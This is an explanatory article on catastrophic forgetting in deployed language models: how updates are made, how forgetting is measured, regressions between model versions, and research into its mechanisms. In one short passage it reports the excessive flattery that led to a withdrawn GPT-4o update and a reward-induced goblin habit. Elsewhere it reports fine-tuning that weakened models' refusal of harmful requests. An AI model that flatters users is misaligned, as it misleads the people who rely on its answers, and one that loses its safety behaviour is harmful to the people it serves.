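# Can continually updated language models in production be protected from catastrophic interference?

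## What is catastrophic interference, and how are deployed models updated?

Catastrophic interference, also called catastrophic forgetting, is the abrupt loss of earlier knowledge or skill when a neural network trains on something new. It matters for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they go out of date as laws change, programmers release new versions of libraries, and companies revise prices. Developers have to update the models to keep them current. An update here means any change to a deployed model or its stored knowledge that alters later answers. Some updates can cause interference. For example, the training that teaches a model this year's tax rules may also make it worse at arithmetic or French.

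### One set of weights for everything

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, together with code that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* (2025) illustrates training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly and repeatedly, over millions of sentences, until plausible words such as "right" or "around" get high probabilities.

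The size of each miss has a standard measure, called the loss. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, defines it as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, added up over the whole training text. That text usually runs to between 1 and 20 trillion tokens. If the model gives "right" a probability of 0.2 and "right" is the next word, the loss is 1.61. At a probability of 0.6 it is only 0.51. For every weight, the training program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. This list of slopes is the gradient, and one step of training is:

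new weights = old weights − (learning rate × gradient)

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step.

This procedure stores facts in shared weights, unlike a customer database, where a clerk can correct one address without changing any other row. The weights that help a language model complete a sentence about driving also help it with tax law, Python code and declining a request for malware. (Some large models send each token through only part of their weights, but each part still serves many subjects.) *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) explains that this sharing allows a network to generalise to new cases and to keep working, somewhat less well, when its input is damaged. French traces catastrophic interference to the same sharing.

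### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

Researchers first observed the effect in networks that were tiny by present standards. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989) taught a network the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, such as 1 + 4 and 4 + 1. Once it had learned them thoroughly, they trained it on the 17 corresponding sums with a 2. According to French, accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the new ones, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth.

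Some forgetting was expected, because people who learn one list of word pairs and then a second list with the same cue words gradually forget part of the first. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a version of this task. After an amount of practice on the second list that left people with about half their answers on the first list correct, the network got almost none right. It learned both lists easily when they were mixed from the start, so it had enough capacity for both, and the forgetting came from learning them in sequence.

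Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another and then had to recognise them. Ratcliff also found that as the networks learned more, their ability to tell studied items from new ones either declined or went up and down, rather than improving as expected.

A modern language model will probably forget less than the 1989 network, which had learned only 17 sums when its accuracy fell from 100% to zero. French describes later work by McRae and Hetherington in which interference disappeared once a network had first trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain, because new examples then resembled what the network had already learned. Language is fairly regular, and today's models have trained on an enormous sample of it. Even so, *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) names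 forgetting of general abilities as the main risk when a language model trains further on new text.

### Stability, plasticity and how to measure them

These experiments reflect a trade-off in any system that learns, including the brain, between plasticity, the capacity to learn something new, and stability, the capacity to keep what it has already learned. According to *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013), a system with too much plasticity constantly forgets earlier material, while one with too much stability cannot encode new material efficiently. A lookup table is perfectly stable but cannot generalise. A language model whose weights never change is also perfectly stable, but it becomes increasingly out of date.

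An evaluation of an update therefore needs at least two numbers. The acquisition rate is the share of test questions that the model answered wrongly before the update and correctly after it. The forgetting rate is the share that it answered correctly before and wrongly after. For example, if a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an update corrects 60 wrong answers but breaks 40 correct ones, its score rises to 720. The acquisition rate is 6% and the forgetting rate is 4%, but the overall score shows only a gain of two percentage points. Some papers may instead divide the 40 losses by the 700 questions that the old version got right, which gives a forgetting rate of 5.7%, so rates from two papers are comparable only if both use the same denominator.

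For a model that learns a series of tasks, researchers often use backward transfer, or BWT. It is the average, over all tasks except the last, of the final accuracy minus the accuracy just after the model learned that task. With T tasks, and with R(j, i) as the accuracy on task i after training on task j:

BWT = [1 / (T − 1)] × Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], for i from 1 to T − 1

For example, a model might learn three tasks in sequence. Its accuracy on task 1 is 0.80 just after it learns the task and 0.60 at the end of training. Its accuracy on task 2 falls from 0.70 to 0.65. Task 3 is excluded because no training follows it. The changes are −0.20 and −0.05, which average −0.125. A negative value means forgetting, while a positive value, which also occurs, means that later training improved the earlier tasks.

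Because BWT is an average, a loss of 0.25 on one task and no loss on the other would also give −0.125, though a user who depends on the first task would see a great difference. BWT is also of little use without a measure of what the model gained, because a model that learned nothing from its later training would score zero, as if it had learned the new tasks without forgetting the old ones.

A network that gives wrong answers about old material may still retain some of what it learned. French reports that Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained networks that seemed to have lost their old associations completely, and that many recovered them very quickly. Some of the old learning must have survived in the weights. Later work found cases where more of it was lost.

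### Deployed models change in releases

Correcting a chatbot usually does not change its weights, though people often assume that it has learned something. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the normal process, in which the developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and deploys it. The developer trains it again only when preparing another version. Telling a model that it did a good job does not affect its weights at all, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (early 2026).

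Sources from later in the year agree. *Continual Learning in Transition*, an August survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes deployed models as revised in successive versions. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (November 2026) calls text memory, such as notes and wikis, the main way today's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) accumulate knowledge. There are exceptions. The code editor Cursor runs a training loop on live use, and researchers are working on models that learn during use. One example is SEAL, a framework in which a model writes its own training material from new input and then updates its weights on it (MIT News, *Teaching large language models to absorb new knowledge*).

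Conversations can still affect the weights, but more slowly. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company retains certain data from users' interactions for training, but by default does not train on business customers' inputs or outputs. A remark made in a chat today might therefore be one of many that affect a later version of the model.

New model versions can follow each other quickly. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra among the leading models. By early December, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, had tested their successors. Developers can make a new version in several ways, and the version number does not indicate which one they used.

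### The routes by which a model changes

| Route | What changes | How often | Are shared weights at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version trained largely afresh | Every weight, from a new starting point | Rarely, because of the cost | There are no old weights to overwrite, but single answers can get worse |
| Continued pretraining (more next-word training on new text) | Usually every weight | When the developer wants newer or more specialised knowledge; no standard schedule | Yes |
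| Fine-tuning (training on a smaller set of examples) | Every weight, or a small added set | During work on a release; at businesses, when their data shift | Yes, unless the added set stays separate |
| Reinforcement learning from user feedback | Usually the existing weights | In batches, before a release | Yes |
| Model editing (a targeted change to one fact) | A few weights, or the model's internal activations | Seldom outside research | Yes, if it alters weights |
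| External memory or retrieval | Documents, notes or database entries | At any time | No |

The third column is the least certain, since developers publish little about their schedules.

Training from scratch is the safest route in one respect, because the developer mixes old and new text from the start, and McCloskey and Cohen's network learned both its lists under that condition. The new version can still get individual cases wrong that the old one got right, which engineers call negative flips. Chen and colleagues point out that full retraining is also too expensive to be practical for frequent updates. Transformer exaggerates in stating that developers must retrain a model on everything it has already learned whenever they want to add something.

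They can instead take a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights, and continue training from it. Continued pretraining uses the same loss and the same kind of step as the original training, but on new text. Hou and colleagues describe the aim as renewing outdated facts while retaining those that time does not affect. After a general election, for instance, the model should give a new answer about who is prime minister and the same answer as before about the boiling point of water, even though training on the new text changes weights that both answers depend on.

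Fine-tuning typically uses pairs of instructions and good responses, and raises the probability of those responses. Both developers and businesses fine-tune models. Baseten (2026), a company that sells model infrastructure, says to retrain a model when the data shift, but it has a commercial interest in making this sound routine and gives no figure for how often customers do it. Many businesses use a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that is trained while the original weights stay frozen. Google, for example, lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way. Switching off the adapter restores the original model exactly, unless the adapter has been merged into the original weights.

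In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The scores often come from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Chen and colleagues describe a common method, proximal policy optimisation, that limits how far each update can shift the probabilities of the answers, but these shifts can still add up over a long run. Users may submit ratings continuously, but the model's weights change only when the developer runs the training.

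Model editing is designed to correct a single wrong fact and leave the rest of a model's knowledge unchanged. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is sceptical of it because nobody yet knows how to reliably remove harmful information from a model's weights, whereas in a retrieval system someone can delete the document that contains it.

Retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), uses a search program to find relevant documents and give them to the model together with the user's question. Chatbots that recall a user's name do something similar with stored notes. Replacing a document can change the model's answers within a minute, without changing any weights. Systems that keep knowledge in text can still update the weights, however. Engram gave models a fixed set of good notes and trained them by reinforcement learning to use those notes better. The resulting weight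 changes raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points across its benchmarks.

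## What is at stake when an update damages a deployed model?

Developers who update a model mostly test what they meant to add. Users depend on thousands of other behaviors that nobody retests. If an update breaks one of these, users and businesses that have built software around the model bear the loss, and the developer may not find out for weeks.

### A hypothetical clinical update

In this example, which is invented along with its numbers, doctors at a hospital use a clinical assistant built on a language model. A new guideline halves the dose of one blood thinner for patients with weak kidneys, and the vendor fine-tunes the model on 2,000 answers that apply the guideline. Before release, the vendor tests the model on 200 questions about that drug, and accuracy has risen from 10% to 96%. On a general medical exam of 1,000 questions, the score falls from 80.0% to 79.7%, and the vendor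 releases the update.

The model now also halves the dose of a second blood thinner, whose guideline has not changed. The two drugs appear in similar sentences, so training on one altered the answers about the other. Only three of the 1,000 exam questions concern the second drug, and the model now gets all three wrong. Those errors account for the whole drop of 0.3 points, but a different choice of 1,000 questions would typically move the score by about a point, so nobody at the vendor has a reason to investigate.

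Doctors at the hospital ask about the second drug 40 times a week. They have little reason to double-check an answer that has been right for months. A patient who gets half the proper dose could have a stroke, and the doctor or the hospital might be liable.

### Correct answers lost between released versions

Real updates also break individual answers while the overall score improves. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) measured this in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, using models that grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. They kept the two prompts fixed, changed only the model version, and compared the grades with human ones from the 2019 and 2020 rounds of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. One prompt, UMBRELA, asks for a grade directly. The other, EXAM, has the model rate how well the passage answers a set of questions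 about the query, and a formula turns those ratings into a grade. A regression, or negative flip, occurs when the old version's grade matches the human grade exactly and the new version's does not.

When UMBRELA moved from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, about 29% of the judgements it had got right became wrong. The paper reports a regression rate of 6.7% and describes it as a share of the judgements that Llama 3 got right, but the figures are consistent only if it is a share of all judgements. Llama 3 matched the human grade in about 23% of cases and Llama 3.1 in about 38%, a rise of 15 points. That rise matches the difference between the 21.8% of judgements that only Llama 3.1 got right and the 6.7% that only Llama 3 got right. Dividing 6.7% by Llama 3's 23% gives the 29%.

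The same correction makes the other families' losses look larger too. The match rates below all use UMBRELA and are averaged over the two years, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Version change | Match rate before | Match rate after | Matches lost, as a share of all judgements | Matches lost, as a share of earlier matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 48% | 49% | 2.3% | 5% |
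| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 43% | 50% | 4.8% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 53% | 58% | 5.7% | 11% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23% | 38% | 6.7% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 59% | 46% | 22.6% | 38% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 58% | 37% | 28.0% | 48% |

GPT-5 Mini's result depends heavily on the prompt. With EXAM, its regression rate was 11.5%, compared with 28.0% under UMBRELA, and the overall match rate rose slightly. This suggests that GPT-5 Mini had kept much of the ability to judge relevance but responded badly to a prompt that had suited its predecessor. The update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, with a regression rate of 4.8% under UMBRELA and 11.5% under EXAM.

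Yu and colleagues also asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to compare the reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash models where the newer one had regressed. With UMBRELA, the most common fault (31.3%) was focusing on a single keyword or detail. In 18.3% of the regressions with EXAM, the newer model reasoned soundly but then gave a score that contradicted its reasoning. The researchers checked 50 of these diagnoses by hand and found them reasonable.

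Some of the regressions are less serious than they sound, because a change from grade 2 to grade 3 counts as a loss even though two human assessors might disagree about which grade is right. Not all of them come from interference, either. Qwen 2.5 has 7 billion weights in this test and Qwen 3 has 8 billion, so Qwen 3 cannot simply be Qwen 2.5 with more training. A search company that replaces one model with the next has to deal with the lost judgements whatever their cause.

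### Software built on a hosted model

Most businesses use a model through an API, which lets their programs send requests to the provider's computers. These programs can fail because of changes a human reader would hardly notice. For example, a billing program that expects a price in a certain field will not find it if the model has moved the field. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models. Output varied most between versions on tasks that required JSON, a strict data format. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra objects, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 changed the types of error their code raised, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python.

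Sonnet 4's code for one database function passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, with no announced change. Chishti and colleagues suspect the provider had changed something. The failure could also have been chance, since they saw identical prompts produce passing code in one run and failing code in another.

They also cite a better-known example, in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, supposedly without any version change. This example is weaker than it looks because the study behind it compared two explicitly different versions, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. The test was also strict, since stray text around good code would make it fail.

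Chauvin and colleagues have stronger evidence that unannounced changes happen. They sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses that each serve one named model) and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so they flagged only shifts far outside an endpoint's usual range. In a little over four months they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, none of which were among OpenAI's 19. The overall rate was about 0.86 changes per endpoint per year.

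The method does not show whether answers got worse or whether the weights changed. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and hosting companies mostly run unmodified. So many of these changes were probably to the serving software or hardware. Two hosts replied to questions about suspected changes but would not give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

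An API name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the name deepseek-chat referred to a succession of models across ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek published notes on these releases, so a customer who read them could have known about the changes. Of the nine providers examined in the paper, eight keep public release notes, but fewer than half document changes in the behaviour of existing versions. None lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one tested in the published safety evaluation.

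### Safety behaviour after ordinary fine-tuning

Some businesses damage a model themselves by fine-tuning it on their own harmless data. In *SafeTune* (2026), researchers trained a small Llama model with 3 billion weights on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but the share of harmful requests that it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5% on one standard test and from 96.0% to 81.5% on another. A clinic that tested only the model's medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

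Paramkusham (2026) found milder effects in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, after fine-tuning three models of 1 to 2.6 billion weights on healthcare, legal and financial data. The two models that had reliably refused harmful requests complied with only 3.3 percentage points more of them on average. The largest increase was 10.3 points, in Google's Gemma-2 2B after healthcare training. Gemma's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions graded from 0 to 1, also fell by 0.056 to 0.069 after healthcare and finance training. Llama 3.2 1B's score rose by about 0.02 after legal and finance training, so the same data can harm one model and slightly help another.

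Paramkusham's first results had shown a much larger collapse in Llama's safety because of a scoring error. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" and missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. When a test shows a dramatic loss of safety, it is worth reading some of the answers before accepting the result.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their general counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than the models they came from, while UltraMedical was consistently safer. Domain training therefore seems to weaken safety behaviour often, though not always. Paramkusham and *SafeTune* both used very small models, so their percentages may not carry over to the large models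 behind major products.

### The cost of never updating

A business could avoid all of these losses by leaving its model alone, but the model's knowledge would go out of date. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, measured this effect with Daily Oracle, a benchmark that turns each day's news into questions asking a model to predict that day's events. They tested eight models on 31,510 questions covering January 2020 to December 2024. Average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, where guessing would score 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on four-option multiple-choice questions. These are relative declines of 21.55% and 11.33%.

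The decline often became steeper after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by about 4% a year before its April 2023 cutoff and by about 19% a year afterwards. Its accuracy on true-or-false questions, however, fell more slowly after the cutoff than before it. Part of the average decline comes from models refusing to predict, which Dai and colleagues counted as a wrong answer. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, ended up at 36% on true-or-false questions, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

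Retrieval helped, but accuracy still fell over time. Dai and colleagues gave the models five relevant news articles per question. None was published later than the day before the event, so the models had to predict the answer, which is harder than looking it up. When the researchers instead supplied the article containing the answer, accuracy reached about 90%, though most models still did somewhat worse on recent events. Dai and colleagues blame outdated internal representations and conclude that models need continued pretraining. That seems plausible for the remaining decline, but the rise to about 90% matters more for a business that mainly needs current facts. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may use supplied articles better.

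Customers often cannot freeze a hosted model, because the provider eventually switches it off. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of these replacements came after the shutdown date, and the median replacement, counting both early and late ones, came 39 days after it. Two coders who read a sample of the late replacements classed 40% as repairs to broken software and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a breakage, so Kim's abstract overstates the problem when it treats all late replacements as applications that had already started failing.

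Longer notice seems to help. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice of retirements, 89% of replacements came late, compared with 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. But the Assistants API is a single case, and people may have planned ahead because leaving it required a rewrite.

Replacing a model required a median of 6 added lines of code when the software only sent prompts, but 693 when the business had fine-tuned the old model, because fine-tuning does not transfer to a new model. About 8% of the genuine replacements in the sample involved silent failures, such as a dog breed identifier that answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Programmers mentioned an evaluation or regression suite in only 4.5% of their notes on these changes, so most of these projects probably switched models without checking for the kind of negative flips that Yu and colleagues found.

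### Other reasons a model gets worse

When users complain that a model has got worse, interference is only one possible cause. Sometimes the weights have not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in its coding tool in March and April 2026 to three changes outside the weights. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. A bug then repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made Claude seem forgetful. A new instruction to keep answers short also reduced the score on one coding evaluation by 3%. Anthropic's internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause of the bug.

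Faults in the systems that run a model can look like damage from an update. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults in August and September 2025. One sent Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third was a compiler bug that could drop the most probable next token. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline in quality partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

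A badly chosen reward changes the weights, but the model learns what the training encouraged rather than losing something it had already learned. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why its models, starting with GPT-5.1, kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about such creatures while training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and further training spread the habit to other modes. The excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025 was a more serious fault of this type.

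A developer can separate these causes by running the old and new checkpoints with identical prompts, settings and servers. If the difference disappears, the weights did not cause it. If it remains, the developer can then check whether the training rewarded the new behaviour. Interference is the likely explanation when the new version started from the old weights and got worse at something its training did not target. Customers of a hosted model can rarely run this comparison, because they control neither the checkpoints nor the servers. Chishti and colleagues could not tell whether the changes they saw came from new weights, new safety policies, the serving system or chance.

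## Why does writing new knowledge disturb old knowledge?

In the invented hospital example, an update about one blood thinner changed the dose that the model gave for another. A linear memory, which is a much simpler system, makes the same kind of mistake. It stores everything in a single grid of numbers, W, and multiplies W by a list of numbers (the key, k) to get an answer (the value), so value = Wk. The key might stand for the name of a drug and the value for its dose. Because every key is multiplied by the same grid, changing the grid for one drug can alter the answer for another.

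### One write, worked by hand

To store a new value, a program first computes what the memory currently gives for the new key. It subtracts this from the correct value to get the error, and then changes the grid:

new W = old W + error × new key (laid out as a row)

If the key has length 1, the memory now gives the correct value exactly. Engineers call this the delta rule. It follows from fitting a linear layer by regression, as *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains, so it is a simple case of the gradient step that trains a language model. Multiplying the changed grid by an old key gives the effect on the old answer:

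new answer for old key = old answer + error × overlap

The overlap between two keys is their dot product, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Keys at right angles have an overlap of zero, so writing to one doesn't change the value stored under the other. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) points out that at any other angle, the correction also affects the old value.

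Suppose the updated drug has the key (0.2, 0.98) and the other drug has the key (1, 0), so their overlap is 0.2. The grid is a single row, (10, 8.16), and gives 10 mg for both drugs. A new guideline cuts the updated drug's dose to 5 mg, so the error is −5 and the row becomes (9, 3.26). The memory now returns 5 mg for the updated drug, as intended, but it also returns 9 mg for the other drug, which was not part of the update.

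With an error of size 1, the same write would move the old answer by 0.2. Over twenty such writes, errors in unrelated directions partly cancel. The expected squared displacement is 20 × 0.2² = 0.8, so the old answer typically moves about 0.9, almost the size of one error. If all twenty errors point the same way, it moves by 4. Real updates may be closer to the second case, since the hospital's vendor trained on 2,000 answers that all lowered a dose.

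Giving every fact a key at right angles to the others would prevent interference, but a key with 1,000 entries allows only 1,000 such directions. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) estimates that, in a simpler memory that adds pairs without correcting errors, the noise in a recalled value grows with the number of stored pairs divided by the number of entries in a key. A memory can hold far more if the right answer only has to score higher than the wrong ones. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives a limit of p facts, where p × log p = d²/2 and d is the number of entries in a key, which gives about 46,000 facts for 1,000 entries. However, the best solution raises each correct score only just above the wrong ones, so a nearly full memory is probably easy to disturb.

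### What the linear memory leaves out

A language model has many layers, so training changes the keys as well as the grid that reads them. The model also chooses among words, so its scores can change a lot before an answer does.

*Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) extends the idea of overlap to neural networks. It replaces the two keys with two lists, one for the old example and one for the new, of how strongly each weight affects the output. If the lists overlap, correcting the new output also moves the old one. For a linear memory and a single new fact, the paper's formula reduces to error × overlap. The formula is exact when developers train only a final linear layer. On two small image benchmarks, it predicted the direction of the drift almost perfectly, and between one and six directions accounted for 50–90% of that drift. For full fine-tuning, the formula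 is an approximation that holds near the starting weights.

A linear approximation can accurately predict the effects of small changes to a model's weights and still fail to predict forgetting, as Su and Zhang (2026) found in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, using models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. For each fact they tracked the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and its strongest rival. The model has forgotten the fact once the margin falls below zero. The approximation predicted how small weight changes would move the margins, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five predictions of actual forgetting failed. In the smallest model, forgetting one fact took a change about 18 times larger than any on which they had checked the approximation.

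Su and Zhang could still put an upper limit on the risk for facts whose sensitivity to the weights changed little compared with their margin. This limit held in all 112 of their test conditions. So the linear picture explains why training does damage, but it predicts much less reliably which facts a long training run will destroy.

### Overlap in real language models

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) provides the most direct test of the overlap idea in a language model. It treats the model's internal representation of a fact's subject as the key. When the new subjects had random identifier strings for names, forgetting stayed between 0 and 4 percentage points even after a million new facts. With meaningful names, it rose sharply as the number of facts grew. The paper also compared four kinds of name at 10,000 facts each, and ranking them by overlap before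 training gave the same order as ranking them by forgetting afterwards. Most updates concern drugs, laws and companies that resemble ones the model already knows, so they will probably cause more forgetting than the random names did.

Overlapping storage seems to be normal in language models. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) found it in all the models it examined and concluded that the extent of the overlap determines how badly repeated edits interfere with other knowledge.

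Overlap can also help, depending on its sign. One training step on a new example changes the loss on an old example by approximately:

−learning rate × (old gradient · new gradient)

If the two gradients point roughly the same way, training on the new fact lowers the old loss and improves the old answer. The old loss rises if they point in opposite directions. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) examined questions that models already answered correctly but whose gradients opposed those of new facts, and found that forgetting was concentrated in the third of these questions with the strongest opposition.

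Training may also increase the overlap. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, trained one copy of a Llama model with 3 billion weights on summarising and another on completing code. The most important weights for the two tasks overlapped little. When one copy learned both tasks in sequence, they overlapped much more. However, the second measurement compares the tasks within one model rather than across two, which could raise the similarity by itself.

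### Words that the new data never use

Much of the damage can occur in a part of the model that the new text hardly seems to involve. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained six models of up to 1.4 billion weights on Korean text and measured how much their loss rose on English and code. They repeated the training, holding one group of weights fixed each time. If holding a group fixed reduces the forgetting, changes to that group must have contributed to it.

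The important group of weights was in the output embeddings, which contain one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model uses that row to score the token as a possible next word. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients, which belong mostly to tokens rare in the Korean text, removed 31–51% of the forgetting in five of the six models without impairing their learning of Korean. Freezing an equal number of weights in the body of the model removed only 0.4–12.3%. The sixth and smallest model collapsed at its normal learning rate but showed the same pattern at a lower one.

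Training a model on Korean text disturbs its English because each time the correct next token is Korean, training raises that token's score and slightly lowers the scores of all others. An English word that never appears as the correct answer therefore has its score lowered thousands of times and never raised.

These pushes would hardly matter if the steps were as small as the gradients. But developers usually train with an optimiser called Adam, which rescales the step for each weight:

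step = learning rate × average gradient / (typical gradient size + ε)

The constant ε is normally 0.00000001. For a steady gradient of 0.0000001, the fraction is 0.91, so the weight moves almost as far as one whose gradient is 10,000 times larger. Han and colleagues raised ε to 0.0001 for the output embeddings only, which reduces the fraction in this example to about 0.001. Words that do appear in the new text have larger gradients, so the change shrinks their updates much less.

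This adjustment removed 39–68% of the forgetting in seven Korean training settings, with models of up to 12 billion weights, and needed no old training data. Adding 1% replay raised the reduction to about 80% in one Qwen model. The results were less consistent for a Pythia model with 410 million weights, where two of six runs recovered little and also learned less Korean. The adjustment has to be made during training, since repairing the output rows afterwards recovered less than 5% of the loss.

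A developer can estimate the risk of interference before training by counting tokens. Han and colleagues calculated what share of the old text consisted of tokens that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For the Pythia model, the share was 34% when the new data was mathematics, 56% when it was code and 63% when it was Korean. Average loss on the old text increased in the same order, by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66.

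The remedy is much weaker when the new text uses familiar words. On English instructions, it removed only 6–15% of the forgetting. Fixing the feed-forward layers in the body of the model removed 28–45% of the forgetting, but also 4–15% of the new learning, because those layers also hold what the model is learning. The remedy therefore looks promising for a company adding a language to its model, but less so for one adding this year's English news.

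### Does a shift in the model's outputs predict forgetting?

A developer would like to detect damage during training without testing every old skill. One candidate measure is KL divergence, which measures how far a new set of probabilities has moved from an old one. It is the average of log(old probability / new probability), weighted by the old probabilities. If a model used to give "right" and "around" a probability of 0.5 each and now gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.02. If the new probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.51.

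Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report in *RL's Razor* that KL divergence, measured only on the new task, predicts forgetting on old ones. They trained a small network to recognise clothing and to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34–58%. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

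Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct digit labels would shift the network's outputs least. Training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that the shift itself contributes to forgetting. But they acknowledge that they cannot explain how a larger shift disrupts old knowledge, and that they did not test the largest models.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a weaker relationship in *Retaining by Doing*. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit accounts for only 27% of the variation. They compared fine-tuning on correct answers the model had written before training, fine-tuning on answers from a larger model, and reinforcement learning. Each cell below gives the KL divergence, followed by the average loss of accuracy on other tasks in percentage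 points.

| Model and new task | Own earlier answers | Larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, following instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzles | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, following instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
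| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic puzzles | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

Reinforcement learning had the smallest shift and the smallest loss in every row, as Shenfeld and colleagues would expect. But of the two kinds of fine-tuning, the one with the larger shift had the smaller loss in four of the six rows. KL divergence is also hard to compare across tasks. A shift of 3.0 went with a loss of 14 points on general knowledge, while a shift of 34.9 went with a loss of 0.9 points on arithmetic.

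Other tests also gave mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six results for each combination of model and task. According to *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), KL divergence tracked forgetting when the researchers trained by trying random changes to the weights, but not when they used reinforcement learning.

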